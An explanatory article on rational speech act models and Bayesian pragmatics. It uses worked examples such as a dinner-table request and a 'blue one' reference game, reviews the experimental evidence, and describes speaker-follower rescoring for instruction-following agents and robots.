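# Rational speech act models and Bayesian pragmatic instruction following in agents and robots

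## What an instruction leaves unsaid

In pragmatic instruction following, a machine treats an instruction as evidence about what a person wants, rather than as a command to carry out word for word. The name comes from pragmatics, the branch of linguistics that studies how context contributes to meaning. Much of the research builds on the rational speech act (RSA) model, in which a listener infers what a speaker meant by considering why the speaker chose those words. Psychologists use RSA to predict how people understand one another, and computer scientists have applied it to software agents and robots that must act on what they hear.

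*Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) includes a test problem in which a person and a robotic assistant are setting a dinner table in a simulated household. The person puts three plates on the table, then says "Could you get the forks and knives?" Almost any human helper would come back with three forks and three knives, yet the sentence gives no number, doesn't mention the table, and is phrased as a question. The instruction is underspecified, meaning that its words leave open something the helper needs in order to carry it out.

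A follower, meaning any model or robot that maps an instruction to actions, could take the sentence in at least four ways:

1. As a question about ability. The speaker wants to know whether the robot can fetch cutlery. The right response is "yes", and the cutlery stays in the drawer.
2. As a command for any forks and knives. Two of each would satisfy it, and so would twelve of each in a heap on the kitchen counter.
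3. As a pointer to a goal. The speaker wants this table ready for three people, so the robot brings three of each and lays them beside the plates.
4. As a sign of a lasting preference. The speaker likes every plate to have a fork and a knife next to it, so when five plates go down tomorrow, the robot brings five of each unasked.

The further a robot's interpretation goes beyond the words of an instruction, the more useful it is when right, and the more ways it can be wrong. A robot that takes the request literally, answers "yes" and stands still is merely useless. A robot that infers the goal behind the request will do well at tonight's dinner, unless a fourth guest is coming. Inferring a lasting preference could save the person from ever asking again, but a single dinner is weak evidence for one, and a robot that gets it wrong will repeat the mistake every evening until someone corrects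 it.

### Saying and meaning

In *Logic and Conversation*, the philosopher Paul Grice (1975) distinguished what a speaker says, which stays close to the conventional meaning of the words, from what the speaker implies by saying it. In his example, A is standing by a car that will not move and says "I am out of petrol." B replies, "There is a garage round the corner." B has literally said only where a garage is, but the reply would be beside the point unless B thought the garage might be open and have petrol to sell, so A can conclude that B thinks so. Grice called this implied meaning an implicature. The hearer derives it by assuming that the speaker is cooperating, and the speaker can cancel it by adding, for example, "though it's probably shut by now".

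Grice broke cooperation down into expectations about quantity (say as much as the purpose requires, and no more), quality (say what is true), relation (be relevant) and manner (be clear). He thought the same expectations govern practical help. Someone who is mending a car and needs four screws expects a helper to hand over four, "rather than two or six". The request for forks is nearly the same. The speaker could leave out the number because the plates already showed it, and a speaker who wanted a different number would have had good reason to mention it. This depends on the speaker knowing that the helper has seen the plates. Grice requires that both parties have the relevant facts available and know or assume that they do. If the robot had been in another room when the plates were set out, a sensible speaker would have asked for three forks.

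Grice also acknowledged that he had written his maxims as if the purpose of talk were to exchange information, and that the scheme needed to be broadened to cover "influencing or directing the actions of others", which includes giving instructions.

Implicature accounts for the number. The step from a question to a request involves an indirect speech act, an utterance that does one thing by way of another. Searle's *Indirect speech acts* (1979) gives the example "I want you to do it", which makes a request by stating the speaker's wishes. Similarly, "Can you open the window?" can be a sincere question about the hearer's ability, as Ruytenbeek explains in *Indirect Speech Acts*, but it can also be a request for fresh air. People barely notice the step. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* points out that someone who hears "Could you close the door?" does not usually answer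 "Yes" but gets up and closes the door.

A robot could sometimes get by with a list of polite formulas. Ruytenbeek reports the linguist Sadock's observation that a sentence with "please" in the middle, such as "Can you please close the window?", can only be read as a request. But a list would miss many requests. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts*, a passenger in a crowded subway says "You're standing on my foot." The speaker almost certainly wants the other person to move, but no part of the sentence marks it as a request. To recognize it as one, the hearer has to ask why anyone would bother to mention it.

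### Words as evidence

Grice's reconstructions are arguments in prose, and they end in a flat conclusion: B thinks that the garage may be open. Goodman and Frank, in *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference*, object that informal theories of this kind predict only the direction of an effect, while the judgments that experimenters collect from people come in degrees. A robot needs degrees too, because it has to weigh the chance of fetching the wrong thing. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs in the light of evidence, supplies them:

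$$P(\text{goal} \mid \text{words}) = \frac{P(\text{words} \mid \text{goal}) \times P(\text{goal})}{\sum_{g} P(\text{words} \mid g) \times P(g)}$$

$P(\text{goal})$ is the prior, the probability the listener gives a goal before hearing anything. $P(\text{words} \mid \text{goal})$ is the likelihood, the probability that a person with that goal would say those words. The left-hand side is the posterior, the probability the listener gives the goal after hearing the words. The sum in the denominator runs over every goal the listener considers and makes the posteriors add up to one.

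Suppose the robot at the table has narrowed the possible goals to two: plates and cutlery for three, or plates, cutlery and bowls for three. The calculation below uses made-up but reasonable numbers.

| Goal | Prior | Likelihood of the words | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plates and cutlery | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.86 |
| Plates, cutlery and bowls | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.08 | 0.14 |

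The sentence does not mention bowls, but it lowers the probability that the person wants them from 0.4 to 0.14, because a person who wanted bowls would usually have named them. The likelihood in the second row is not zero because people also ask for things one at a time. In ten of their 25 household problems, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues gave the person more than one utterance, such as "Can you get the plates?" and then "Bring the bowls too!"

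The prior can outweigh the words. In a household that has soup nine evenings out of ten, the robot might start with a probability of 0.9 on the bowls. The same sentence, with the same likelihoods, then lowers that probability only to 0.69, and the robot should probably expect another request.

Bayes' rule also shows why the robot cannot get the number three from the words. A person setting the table for three and a person setting it for four are about equally likely to say "the forks and knives", so the phrase barely changes the robot's prior. The same rule applies to actions, and the three plates are evidence for a table of three. Someone who expected four people would probably have put out a fourth plate before turning to the cutlery. If the chance of stopping at three plates is 0.9 for a table of three and 0.3 for a table of four, and the robot initially considered the two equally likely,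 it now assigns a probability of 0.75 to a table of three.

### How people choose, roughly

Justifying the likelihoods in the table requires a theory of how people choose what to do and say. The simplest theory, that they always choose the best available option, is too brittle for a robot. If the person once takes a roundabout path to the cupboard, a robot using this theory assigns that action zero likelihood under the true goal, and Bayes' rule can never raise the goal's probability above zero again. Assuming that people choose at random avoids this problem but gives the robot no way to infer the goal, since every goal then predicts the same behaviour.

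Most models in this field use a compromise, the softmax choice rule (economists and roboticists also speak of Boltzmann choice). A person picks better options more often, but not always:

$$P(\text{option}) = \frac{e^{\beta \times \text{value}(\text{option})}}{\sum_{o} e^{\beta \times \text{value}(o)}}$$

The rationality parameter $\beta$ sets how reliably the modelled person picks the best option. When $\beta$ is zero, the choice is random, and as $\beta$ grows, the probability of choosing the best option approaches one. Goodman and Frank apply the rule to a speaker choosing among possible utterances. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues apply it to physical actions, replacing value with negative cost.

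A person who wants bowls can name them in the request or leave them out. If naming them is one unit better, since it saves asking twice, this person leaves them out 27% of the time when $\beta$ is 1, 20% when it is 1.4 (the likelihood in the table), and 5% when it is 3. If the short request is one unit better for a person who does not want bowls, that person names them at the same rates. The rationality parameter $\beta$ therefore controls how much a listener should infer from an omission. Starting from the same prior of 0.6 for cutlery alone, a listener who sets $\beta$ to 0 stays at 0.6, while one who sets it to 3 ends up at 0.97.

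Nobody knows the correct value of the rationality parameter for a given person in advance, so Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' assistant spreads probability over 33 values between 1/8 and 32 and updates it while observing the person's actions. When one of two options is a single unit better, a person at the lowest value picks it 53% of the time, and a person at the highest value picks it practically every time. Goodman and Frank caution that RSA describes the rationality that listeners attribute to speakers, perhaps optimistically, and that how rational speakers really are is a separate question.

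### Goals, plans and reward functions

So far "what the person wants" has stood for several things that an agent has to keep apart.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues define a goal as a set of end states. One goal, for example, includes every state with three plates, three forks and three knives on the table, whichever forks they are and whoever carried them. Their assistant considers twelve goals: plates alone, plates with forks and knives, or plates with forks, knives and bowls, each for one, two, three or four people.

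A plan is a course of action that leads to the goal, and when two parties work together, it also specifies who does what. One goal usually allows many plans. The person could fetch the forks and leave the knives to the robot, or sit down and leave everything to the robot. Cost separates sensible plans from silly ones. The same researchers used a puzzle world of keys and locked doors in which picking up a key costs the person five units and the robot one, so a good joint plan mostly sends the robot for the keys.

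People tend to state their plans and leave out their goals. "Could you get the forks and knives?" describes the robot's share of the work but not its purpose. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues model the speaker as having a joint plan in mind and saying only a few salient steps of it, because long utterances take effort. The robot has to infer the rest of the plan, and the goal behind it, from those steps.

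A reward function is a rule that scores outcomes, and researchers use it to represent what a person prefers across situations. A goal only separates end states that satisfy it from those that do not, whereas a reward function can also rank them. For example, it can score three matching forks above three odd ones, and two forks above none if the third is in the dishwasher. It also still applies when the situation changes, which makes it the natural way to represent the lasting preference in the fourth reading. However, an agent can learn very little about a person's reward function from one request. "A fork and a knife beside every plate" and "three forks and three knives at every meal" are different reward functions that both fit tonight's dinner, which has three plates, but they would favor different table settings if someone put out five.

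### The missing ingredient

To infer a plan, a goal or a reward function from an instruction using Bayes' rule, an agent needs the probability that a person with that plan, goal or reward function would have given the instruction. A dictionary does not contain this information, because it relates words to things and actions, not to what a speaker wants. The agent's speaker model consists of its assumptions about what people would say given what they want.

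In the bowls example, the speaker model was just the pair of numbers 0.8 and 0.2. If the model instead describes someone who always lists everything they want, leaving out the bowls proves that they aren't wanted. If it describes someone who asks for one kind of thing at a time, the agent can infer nothing from the omission. The sentence, the plates and the room are the same in each case. An agent needs a speaker model to interpret an instruction because the instruction is data that someone with a goal produced.

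## The rational speech act model, step by step

In the dinner-table example, the speaker model was a pair of made-up numbers, 0.8 and 0.2. RSA calculates such numbers from what the words literally mean and what else the speaker could have said.

A smaller scene makes the calculation easier to follow. A robot has a blue square, a blue circle and a green square in front of it, and a person says "the blue one". Two objects are blue, so the request is ambiguous. But a person who wanted the circle could have said "the circle", which fits only one object, while no single word picks out the blue square. This gives the robot a reason to reach for the square, and the formulas below calculate how strong that reason is.

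### Three formulas

The literal listener is a model of a hearer who uses only what the words mean and what is in view:

$$P_{\text{literal}}(m \mid u) \propto [\![u]\!](m) \times P(m)$$

Here $u$ is an utterance, $m$ is something the speaker might mean (in this scene, one of the objects), and $P(m)$ is the prior. The bracketed term is 1 if the utterance is true of $m$ and 0 if it is not. The sign $\propto$ means "is proportional to", so the probabilities come from computing the right-hand side for every option and dividing by the total, which makes them add up to one. The literal listener rules out every meaning the utterance does not fit and keeps the rest.

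The pragmatic speaker picks words according to how well that listener would understand them:

$$P_{\text{speaker}}(u \mid m) \propto e^{\beta \times (\ln P_{\text{literal}}(m \mid u) - C(u))}$$

This is the softmax rule with the same rationality parameter $\beta$ and with the value of an utterance written out. An utterance is valuable if the literal listener, on hearing it, would give the right meaning a high probability. The logarithm of that probability is 0 when the probability is 1, about −0.69 when it is one half, and minus infinity when it is 0. The cost $C(u)$ lowers the utterance's value and can stand for its length, the difficulty of finding the word, or anything else that makes it harder to produce.

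The pragmatic listener then applies Bayes' rule, with the pragmatic speaker as the likelihood:

$$P_{\text{pragmatic}}(m \mid u) \propto P_{\text{speaker}}(u \mid m) \times P(m)$$

The literal listener mainly prevents an endless regress in which a listener reasons about a speaker who reasons about a listener, and so on. Linguists do not claim that such listeners exist. Degen (2023) notes in *The Rational Speech Act Framework* that modellers usually treat the literal listener as a "dummy" component that ties the calculation to the dictionary meanings of words.

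*A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (Scontras, Tessler and Franke, 2021) rearranges the speaker formula into three factors: whether the words are true, how much they narrow down the possible referents, and how little effort they take. These correspond to Grice's maxims of quality, quantity and manner. Raising the rationality parameter $\beta$ strengthens informativeness and economy but has no effect on truth, so a modelled speaker with $\beta$ at zero picks at random among the true descriptions and never says anything false. Real people do misname things, so *Reasoning in Reference Games* (Franke and Degen, 2016) adds a small constant to the speaker formula, which gives false descriptions a little probability. A robot would need something similar, because otherwise a single wrong word would permanently rule out the right object.

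### Working out "the blue one"

Suppose the person can say one of four words (blue, green, square, circle), that all four cost nothing, and that the robot initially considers the three objects equally likely. The literal listener's probabilities follow from counting the objects that each word fits:

| Word | Blue square | Blue circle | Green square |
|---|---|---|---|
| blue | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| green | 0 | 0 | 1 |
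| square | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| circle | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Without costs, the speaker formula simplifies because $e^{\beta \ln x} = x^{\beta}$. For each object, one raises the numbers in its column to the power $\beta$ and divides each result by the sum of the results. For the blue circle at $\beta = 1$, "blue" scores 0.5 and "circle" scores 1, so the speaker says "blue" with probability 0.5/1.5, or about 0.33. At $\beta = 4$, "blue" scores $0.5^4 = 0.0625$ and "circle" still scores 1, so the probability of "blue" falls to 0.0625/1.0625, or about 0.06. For the blue square, "blue" and "square" always score the same, so each has probability one half whatever $\beta$ is.

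| Object the speaker means | Says "blue" at $\beta = 1$ | Says "blue" at $\beta = 4$ | Other word that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue square | 0.50 | 0.50 | square |
| Blue circle | 0.33 | 0.06 | circle |
| Green square | 0 | 0 | green, square |

Finally, the pragmatic listener multiplies each of these by the prior of 1/3 and rescales. At $\beta = 1$ the blue square gets 0.167 and the blue circle 0.111, which rescale to 0.60 and 0.40. At $\beta = 4$ they get 0.167 and 0.020, which rescale to 0.89 and 0.11. The literal listener gave each object 0.50. Scontras and colleagues also get 0.60 for the blue square in this scene at $\beta = 1$.

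Lengthening the chain of reasoning has a small effect. If the speaker reasons about this pragmatic listener instead of the literal one, and a further listener reasons about that speaker, the probability of the blue square rises from 0.60 to 0.64 at $\beta = 1$. Raising $\beta$ has a much larger effect.

The prior can reverse the result. If the robot thinks a request for the blue circle is twice as likely as a request for either square, the blue square's posterior probability is only 0.43 at $\beta = 1$, but still 0.81 at $\beta = 4$. For the two blue objects to end up equally probable, the circle's prior must be 1.5 times the square's at $\beta = 1$ and 8.5 times at $\beta = 4$.

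Modellers also have to decide whether the literal listener shares the robot's prior, and Degen lists this as a point on which RSA models differ. With the uneven prior and $\beta = 1$, sharing it lowers the probability of the blue square from 0.43 to 0.33. The odds of the square against the circle are then the same as in the prior, so the pragmatic inference has disappeared. This happens because a speaker who knows that the listener already expects the circle can safely say "blue" to mean the circle.

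Costs can also cancel the inference. If "circle" costs 0.69 more than the other words (perhaps because the object is an odd bracket whose name few people remember), then "blue" and "circle" are equally good ways to ask for it, and the robot is back at 50/50 for any value of $\beta$. Goodman and Frank describe experiments in which some messages cost money or took longer to enter on an on-screen keyboard, and participants adjusted their interpretations to the cost as RSA predicts.

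### The betting experiment

The blue-square scene comes from the first test of the model, *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games* (Frank and Goodman, 2012), which asked people online to place bets. Everyone saw three objects that varied on two of three features (colour, shape and texture) and shared the third. One group bet on which word they would use for a marked object, for example "blue" or "circle". Another group learned that someone had used a particular word and bet on which object that person meant. A third group also bet on the object, but knew only that the speaker had used a word they did not know. The third group's bets served as the prior, which measures which objects people expect a speaker to mean before they have any information from the word.

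*Supplementary Materials for Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games* (Frank and Goodman, 2012) reports 745 participants, of whom 206 were speakers, 263 were listeners and 276 gave the prior. Each person's bets counted for only one display, and the displays covered seven types of arrangement. The model had no free parameters. Its rationality parameter was 1, every word had the same cost, and the prior came from the third group.

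The model's predictions correlated with the speakers' average bets at 0.98 and with the listeners' at 0.99, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relation. The prior alone barely correlated with the listeners' bets (0.19). The 0.99 somewhat overstates the model's success, because in many displays the word either singled out an object or ruled it out, and any sensible model gets those right. After Frank and Goodman removed the predictions of 0 and 100, the correlation with the listeners' bets fell to 0.87.

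### Inferring what the speaker is getting at

So far the robot has known what the speaker was trying to do, namely pick out one object. Often it has to infer that as well. Linguists speak of the question under discussion, the question that an utterance is meant to answer, and RSA can treat it as one more unknown, $q$:

$$P_{\text{pragmatic}}(m, q \mid u) \propto P_{\text{speaker}}(u \mid m, q) \times P(m) \times P(q)$$

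The speaker formula changes in one place. The speaker now cares only whether the literal listener gets the right answer to $q$, not whether the listener gets everything right. In effect, this adds Grice's expectation of relevance.

Degen illustrates this with a plate of four cookies and the sentence "Alex ate some of the cookies." Taken literally, the sentence is true even if Alex ate all four. If the question was whether Alex ate all four, "all" would have answered it, so a speaker who says "some" probably means that a few are left. In the basic model at $\beta = 1$, the literal listener assigns a probability of 0.25 to Alex having eaten all four, and the pragmatic listener assigns 0.06. If the question was only whether Alex ate any, "some" answers it as well as "all" does, and the listener should infer less from the speaker's choice of "some."

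When the listener does not know which question the speaker is addressing, inferring it can lead to a reading that contradicts the literal words. In an example from Goodman and Frank, someone says that an electric kettle cost a thousand dollars. The speaker might be reporting the price or complaining about it. Because hardly any kettle costs that much, the speaker is more likely to be complaining.

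Suppose a robot hears a person say, "This box weighs a ton." The box weighs a ton with probability 0.001 and twenty kilos otherwise. A twenty-kilo box is too heavy for the person to lift with probability 0.1, and a one-ton box certainly is. The person can say "twenty kilos" or "a ton", and is equally likely to want to report the weight or to convey whether they can lift the box.

- If the purpose is the weight, nobody calls a twenty-kilo box a ton.
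- If the purpose is lifting, and the person cannot lift the box, "a ton" would leave the literal listener certain of that, and "twenty kilos" would leave the listener at 0.1. At $\beta = 1$ the person says "a ton" 91% of the time.
- If the purpose is lifting and the person can manage, "a ton" would give the wrong answer, so they do not say it.

After applying Bayes' rule, the robot assigns a probability of 98% to an ordinary box and 99% to the lifting purpose, and it is certain that the person can't lift the box. It is certain only because the example gives people no other reason to exaggerate. Goodman and Frank report that full models of this kind account for nearly all the explainable variation in how people interpret hyperbole, irony and simple metaphors. Like this example, those models depend on the modeller's list of possible purposes.

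The same method accounts for what the speaker knows. In an experiment that Goodman and Frank describe, people heard that some of the letters had checks inside, and their interpretation depended on whether the speaker had already opened every letter. Similarly, suppose the person instructing the robot is across the room and can make out colours but not shapes. They couldn't have known to say "circle", so the robot should infer nothing from the word's absence and stay at 50/50.

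### The modeller chooses the alternatives

The pragmatic listener's conclusion rests on what the speaker did not say. In the blue-square example, the alternatives were four words that somebody wrote down in advance. Changing the list changes the answer:

| What the robot assumes the person could have said | Blue square at $\beta = 1$ | Blue square at $\beta = 4$ |
|---|---|---|
| blue, green, square, circle | 0.60 | 0.89 |
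| the same without "circle" | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| the four words plus "blue square", "blue circle" and "green square" | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| the same seven, with each two-word phrase costing 1 | 0.58 | 0.88 |

If "circle" is not on the list, the robot reaches for the wrong object, because "blue" is then the only way to ask for the blue circle, while the blue square can also be called "square". This could easily happen outside a laboratory, where many objects have names that the robot's designers know and the person does not, or the reverse.

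Ordinary speech has no fixed list of alternative utterances. Franke and Degen point out that "I hurt my finger" suggests the speaker did not hurt a thumb, because "thumb" is a short word that comes readily to mind. "I hurt my toe" rules out the big toe much less strongly, since "big toe" comes to mind less readily. A theory of alternatives would have to explain that difference, and Degen concedes that RSA "simply is not a theory of alternatives".

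She counts this as a potential advantage, because researchers can test rival lists of alternatives in the same model to see which best predicts what people say and understand. Older linguistic theories contrast "some" only with "all", but experiments show that people find "some" a less natural description of a small set when "two" and "three" are available. RSA reproduces that result once the number words are on the list. Utterance costs also help. As the last row of the table shows, longer phrases can be added without upsetting the inference if they take enough effort to say.

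These replies work well for experiments. Scontras and colleagues note that an experiment often determines its own alternatives, since participants can choose only from the options on the screen. They also acknowledge that the RSA literature has not settled on best practices for cases where nothing determines the alternatives, and a robot in a kitchen is such a case. The robot cannot consider every alternative either, because, as Degen observes, exact Bayesian inference becomes intractable for large problems. Researchers have started to combine RSA with neural language models partly for this reason.

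### Do people reason like this?

RSA can closely fit average responses even if no individual reasons as the model describes. Suppose ten listeners each choose the blue square 60% of the time, as RSA predicts at $\beta = 1$. The average would also be 60% if two listeners always chose it and the other eight tossed a coin, but none of them would be behaving as the model predicts.

Franke and Degen looked for such differences. Their participants saw cartoon monsters and robots wearing hats or scarves, and got a picture message, supposedly from another player, showing one feature. In one display, a robot and a green monster both wore a red hat, and the message was "red hat". The sender could have pointed out the monster by sending "green monster", but no message existed for "robot", so the robot was the better guess.

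Displays like this one are easy because the listener only has to imagine a speaker who picks a true message at random, as *High Performance on a Pragmatic Task* explains. Such a speaker always sends "red hat" for the robot but only half the time for the monster. In harder displays, each candidate has the same number of true messages, so the listener has to assume that the speaker tries to be informative. The blue-square scene is one of the harder displays, since two words fit the blue square and two fit the blue circle.

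On average, 51 listeners chose the intended object 77% of the time in the easy displays and 57% in the hard ones, according to the summary in *The Role of Reinforcement Learning in Pragmatic Reasoning Tasks*. The 57% was significantly above chance, but it averaged over listeners who behaved differently. Individuals were fairly consistent, and in each condition each person either split their choices about evenly or picked the intended object at least three times out of four. One cluster guessed in both conditions. Franke and Degen compared a model in which everyone reasons as RSA describes with one that mixes literal, partly pragmatic and fully pragmatic reasoners. The mixture model predicted the data better, especially for listeners, under a comparison method that penalizes its extra flexibility.

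People seem to differ in similar ways on other tasks. *Sources of individual variability in a pragmatic reference game* cites a study of the inference from "some" to "not all" that found three groups of people: those who responded pragmatically, those who responded literally and those who were inconsistent.

In *Reevaluating pragmatic reasoning in language games*, Sikos, Venhuizen and colleagues (2021) raised a more basic doubt about whether the 2012 experiment needed a pragmatic model at all. They sorted its displays by how much reasoning could help. In about a third, the word fitted only one object. In about 40%, reasoning could not resolve the ambiguity. Only about 17% were like the blue-square scene, where pragmatic reasoning favours one object. Even in that scene, the published results show that listeners who heard a colour word split their bets about equally between the two candidates.

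They then ran a larger version, with 3,374 participants in its first experiment, and compared RSA with a simpler baseline, a literal listener that starts from the measured prior. RSA's predictions correlated with the listeners' choices at 0.87, but the baseline did at least as well. In most of the displays where pragmatic reasoning could have helped, RSA correctly predicted that listeners would not show it. This can happen when the prior favours the other object strongly enough to cancel the inference, as in the uneven-prior calculation above. Across three experiments, Sikos and colleagues found only modest evidence of pragmatic listening in these one-shot web games.

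The case against RSA is a little weaker than that sounds. Sikos and colleagues also discuss an earlier replication that used only displays like the blue-square one, with a green circle, a green square and a blue circle. People rarely expected a speaker to mean the green circle (12%, against 30% for the green square and 58% for the blue circle). Yet 64% chose the green circle on hearing "green", and 35% did on hearing "circle". Sikos and colleagues regard this as mixed evidence, since most people who heard "circle" chose the blue circle, which they had expected anyway. But the baseline predicts 29% and 17%, and RSA at $\beta = 1$ predicts 38% and 24%. Both underestimate how often people chose the green circle, but RSA is closer for both words.

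The artificial setting may also affect the results. Participants in a one-shot game see a single display from a fictional stranger, and they have little motivation to think hard about that stranger's choice of words. It is hard to know how much to discount the results for this reason. Sikos and colleagues tried to raise listeners' engagement in their third experiment, and their overall conclusion stayed the same.

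For a robot listener, though, the evidence about human speakers is more important, because the robot can draw the inference if speakers' word choices justify it, whether or not human listeners would. Sikos and colleagues' speaker data support RSA. When one word was more informative than another, speakers strongly preferred it. In one type of display, with a blue boot, a blue mitt and a green boot, speakers who meant the mitt said "blue" only 6% of the time, and speakers who meant the green boot said "boot" only 10% of the time. These rates correspond to a rationality parameter between about 3 and 4.

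If a robot uses these speakers' word choices as the likelihood and starts with equal priors, it should assign the blue boot a probability of 0.84 after hearing "blue" and 0.87 after hearing "boot". The speakers said "boot" for the blue boot 68% of the time, although the two words were equally informative, and the basic model does not predict this preference. They were choosing between two words on a screen for another person, so these numbers may not apply to free speech addressed to a machine.

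### Saying more than necessary

When people choose their own words, they often give more detail than the listener needs, which the basic model has trouble explaining. "Circle" already singles out the blue circle, so adding "blue" takes effort without making the literal listener any more certain. In the table above, with a cost of 1 for two-word phrases and $\beta$ at 4, the modelled speaker says "blue circle" less than 2% of the time when asking for that object. Goodman and Frank acknowledge that helpful speakers often over-specify, and suggest that this may be a reasonable precaution when the speaker isn't sure the listener will draw the intended inference.

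Another reply changes the literal listener. The basic model treats each word as either true or false of an object, but Scontras and colleagues note that the formulas also work with values in between, and they point to a 2020 model by Degen and colleagues that uses such graded meanings to explain over-informative descriptions. Suppose a colour word fits the right objects to degree 0.95 and the wrong ones to degree 0.05, while a shape word is less dependable, at 0.8 and 0.2, perhaps because the circle is slightly squashed. With these invented values, "circle" makes the literal listener only 67% sure of the blue circle, and "blue circle" raises that to 79%. The extra word is now informative, so a speaker may find it worth the effort. Adding a shape word to a colour word helps less, since "green" alone already makes the literal listener 90% sure of the green square and "green square" raises that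 only to 94%.

A robot can easily follow a redundant description, but it has more difficulty when a person who usually gives both colour and shape says only "the blue one". That person could have said "blue square" or "blue circle" with almost no extra effort, so their choice of "blue" over "circle" is weaker evidence that they mean the blue square. The robot should give the blue square a probability of about 0.65 (third row of the table), whereas a robot that assumes speakers use only one word would wrongly give it 0.89. Human listeners seem to make a similar adjustment. *A model of rational interlocutors* (Wu and Cai, 2026) cites an eye-tracking study in which people stopped reading a contrast into words like "tall" when the speaker kept mislabelling objects and giving redundant descriptions.

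## Learned followers that check their reading against a speaker model

RSA requires a complete list of what the speaker might mean and another of what the speaker might have said. The blue-square scene had three possible meanings and four possible utterances, but directions through a building are much harder to list. In a widely used navigation dataset, the average instruction is 29 words long, and a vocabulary of a thousand words allows 10^87 strings of that length. The speaker formula would have to sum over all of them. Naszádi, Oliehoek and Monz (2024), in *Communicating with Speakers and Listeners of Different Pragmatic Levels*, describe this sum as the most computationally demanding step in the recursion and note that it cannot be computed when the set of possible utterances is infinite.

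Researchers trained two neural networks on pairs of instructions and correct action sequences: a follower, which turns an instruction into actions, and a speaker, which turns actions into an instruction. In a procedure called rescoring, the follower generates candidate action sequences, the speaker scores how likely the instruction is given each one, and the agent picks the candidate with the best combined score from the two networks.

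### The scoring rule

For an instruction $d$ and a list of candidate routes $R(d)$, the agent chooses

$$\underset{r \in R(d)}{\arg\max}\; P_{\text{speaker}}(d \mid r)^{\lambda} \times P_{\text{follower}}(r \mid d)^{1-\lambda}$$

The weight $\lambda$ ranges from 0, where only the follower's score counts, to 1, where only the speaker's score counts. Setting $\lambda$ to 1 is equivalent to Bayes' rule with a uniform prior over the candidates.

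*Speaker-Follower Models for Vision-and-Language Navigation* (Fried, Hu and colleagues, 2018) gives an example of how the speaker model can override the follower's choice. The instruction included "Walk into bedroom. Make left at table clock", and there was one bedroom on the left and one on the right. On its own, the follower entered the left one, which had no table clock.

Suppose the follower gives the left bedroom a probability of 0.6 and the right one 0.3 (all numbers here are invented). The speaker generates an instruction one word at a time, so the instruction's probability is the product of its words' probabilities. Suppose every word except "clock" has the same probability for both routes, while "clock" has a probability of 0.1 on the route that passes a clock and 0.002 on the other. The other words multiply both scores by the same factor, so they don't affect the comparison.

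| Route | Follower | "clock" under the speaker | Score at λ = 0.1 | Score at λ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left bedroom | 0.6 | 0.002 | 0.34 | 0.003 |
| Right bedroom | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.27 | 0.106 |

The speaker model reverses the follower's choice once the speaker's weight exceeds 0.15. At 0.95, the weight Fried, Hu and colleagues chose, the right bedroom is favored by about 40 to 1.

A speaker model can catch a follower's mistakes even though both are trained on the same pairs of instructions and routes. A plausible reason is that a follower can complete most of its training routes while making little use of words like "clock", whereas the speaker has to give every word in the instruction a probability, so a word that doesn't fit the route lowers the whole score.

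The speaker model also replaces the list of alternatives, because its probabilities add up to one over all the sentences it could write. If people would normally describe a route in some other way, the model has little probability left for the sentence they actually used. Fried, Andreas and Klein (2017), in *Unified Pragmatic Models for Generating and Following Instructions*, give the example of an agent told to walk along a blue carpet and pass two objects. Without rescoring, their follower took a long route that passed two objects and ended at a sofa. A person describing that route would probably have said "go to the sofa", so the follower stopped earlier when the speaker model rescored its routes.

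This trained speaker does not reason about a listener, so it differs from the pragmatic speaker of RSA. Any informativeness in its choices has to come from the people whose instructions it learned to copy. *Colors in Context* (2017) describes two ways to build a pragmatic listener, either deriving it directly from a speaker or starting from a literal listener and adding two layers of reasoning. The followers described here use the first.

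### From describing objects to following directions

Researchers applied the method to systems that speak before applying it to systems that listen. Golland, Liang and Klein (2010), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Generating Spatial Descriptions*, used 3D models of furnished rooms with an average of 22 objects each. The system had to point out one object with a phrase such as "right of" plus the name of another object, and a human listener then clicked on the object they thought it meant. A speaker trained to copy people's phrases succeeded 38% of the time. A second speaker tried every available phrase on a listener model trained on the same data and chose the one that gave the intended object the highest probability. It succeeded 53% of the time, compared with 41% for phrases chosen by people. However, the first speaker was scored on all the phrases it might produce, weighted by their probabilities,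 and the second only on its single best phrase, so part of the gain may come from always using the top-ranked phrase rather than from the listener model.

Trying every phrase was feasible because ten prepositions and some twenty objects make only a couple of hundred phrases. *Reasoning about Pragmatics with Neural Listeners and Speakers* (Andreas and Klein, 2016) extended the approach to free-form sentences. Its system described one of two clip-art scenes so that a person could tell which one it meant. "The owl is wearing a hat" doesn't help if the owl wears a hat in both. A captioning model generated candidate sentences from the target scene alone, and a listener model scored how well each one singled out that scene. People picked the right scene 64% of the time from the captioning model's own sentences and 81% of the time from sentences chosen using the listener's scores.

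Choosing sentences by the listener's score alone made them effective but ungrammatical. Giving the captioning model a weight of just 0.02 made them about as fluent as ordinary captions, with little loss of accuracy.

Fried, Andreas and Klein applied the method to followers and to long sequences of actions. In one task an agent navigated virtual hallways. In three others it carried out five instructions in a row, such as mixing the contents of coloured beakers. The follower proposed 40 candidates in both conditions, so they differed only in whether the speaker's score was used. Using the score added 3 to 5 points of accuracy on single-sentence hallway directions and 9 to 11 on complete ones, where an early mistake spoils the steps after it. On the other three tasks it added 2.3, 1.8 and 0 points.

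Some of the gain could come from having more networks, since the rescored system averaged ten followers and ten speakers. Fried, Andreas and Klein therefore tested twenty followers with no speakers. On single-sentence hallway directions, ten extra followers added 0.1 points, while ten speakers added 3.2. On a task that involved moving figures around a scene, ten extra followers added 1.0 points and ten speakers added 1.8, so 0.8 points were specific to the speakers.

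The same paper reports far larger gains when the system gave the instructions. Human followers reached the right result 12 to 46 percentage points more often when a listener model had rescored the system's directions.

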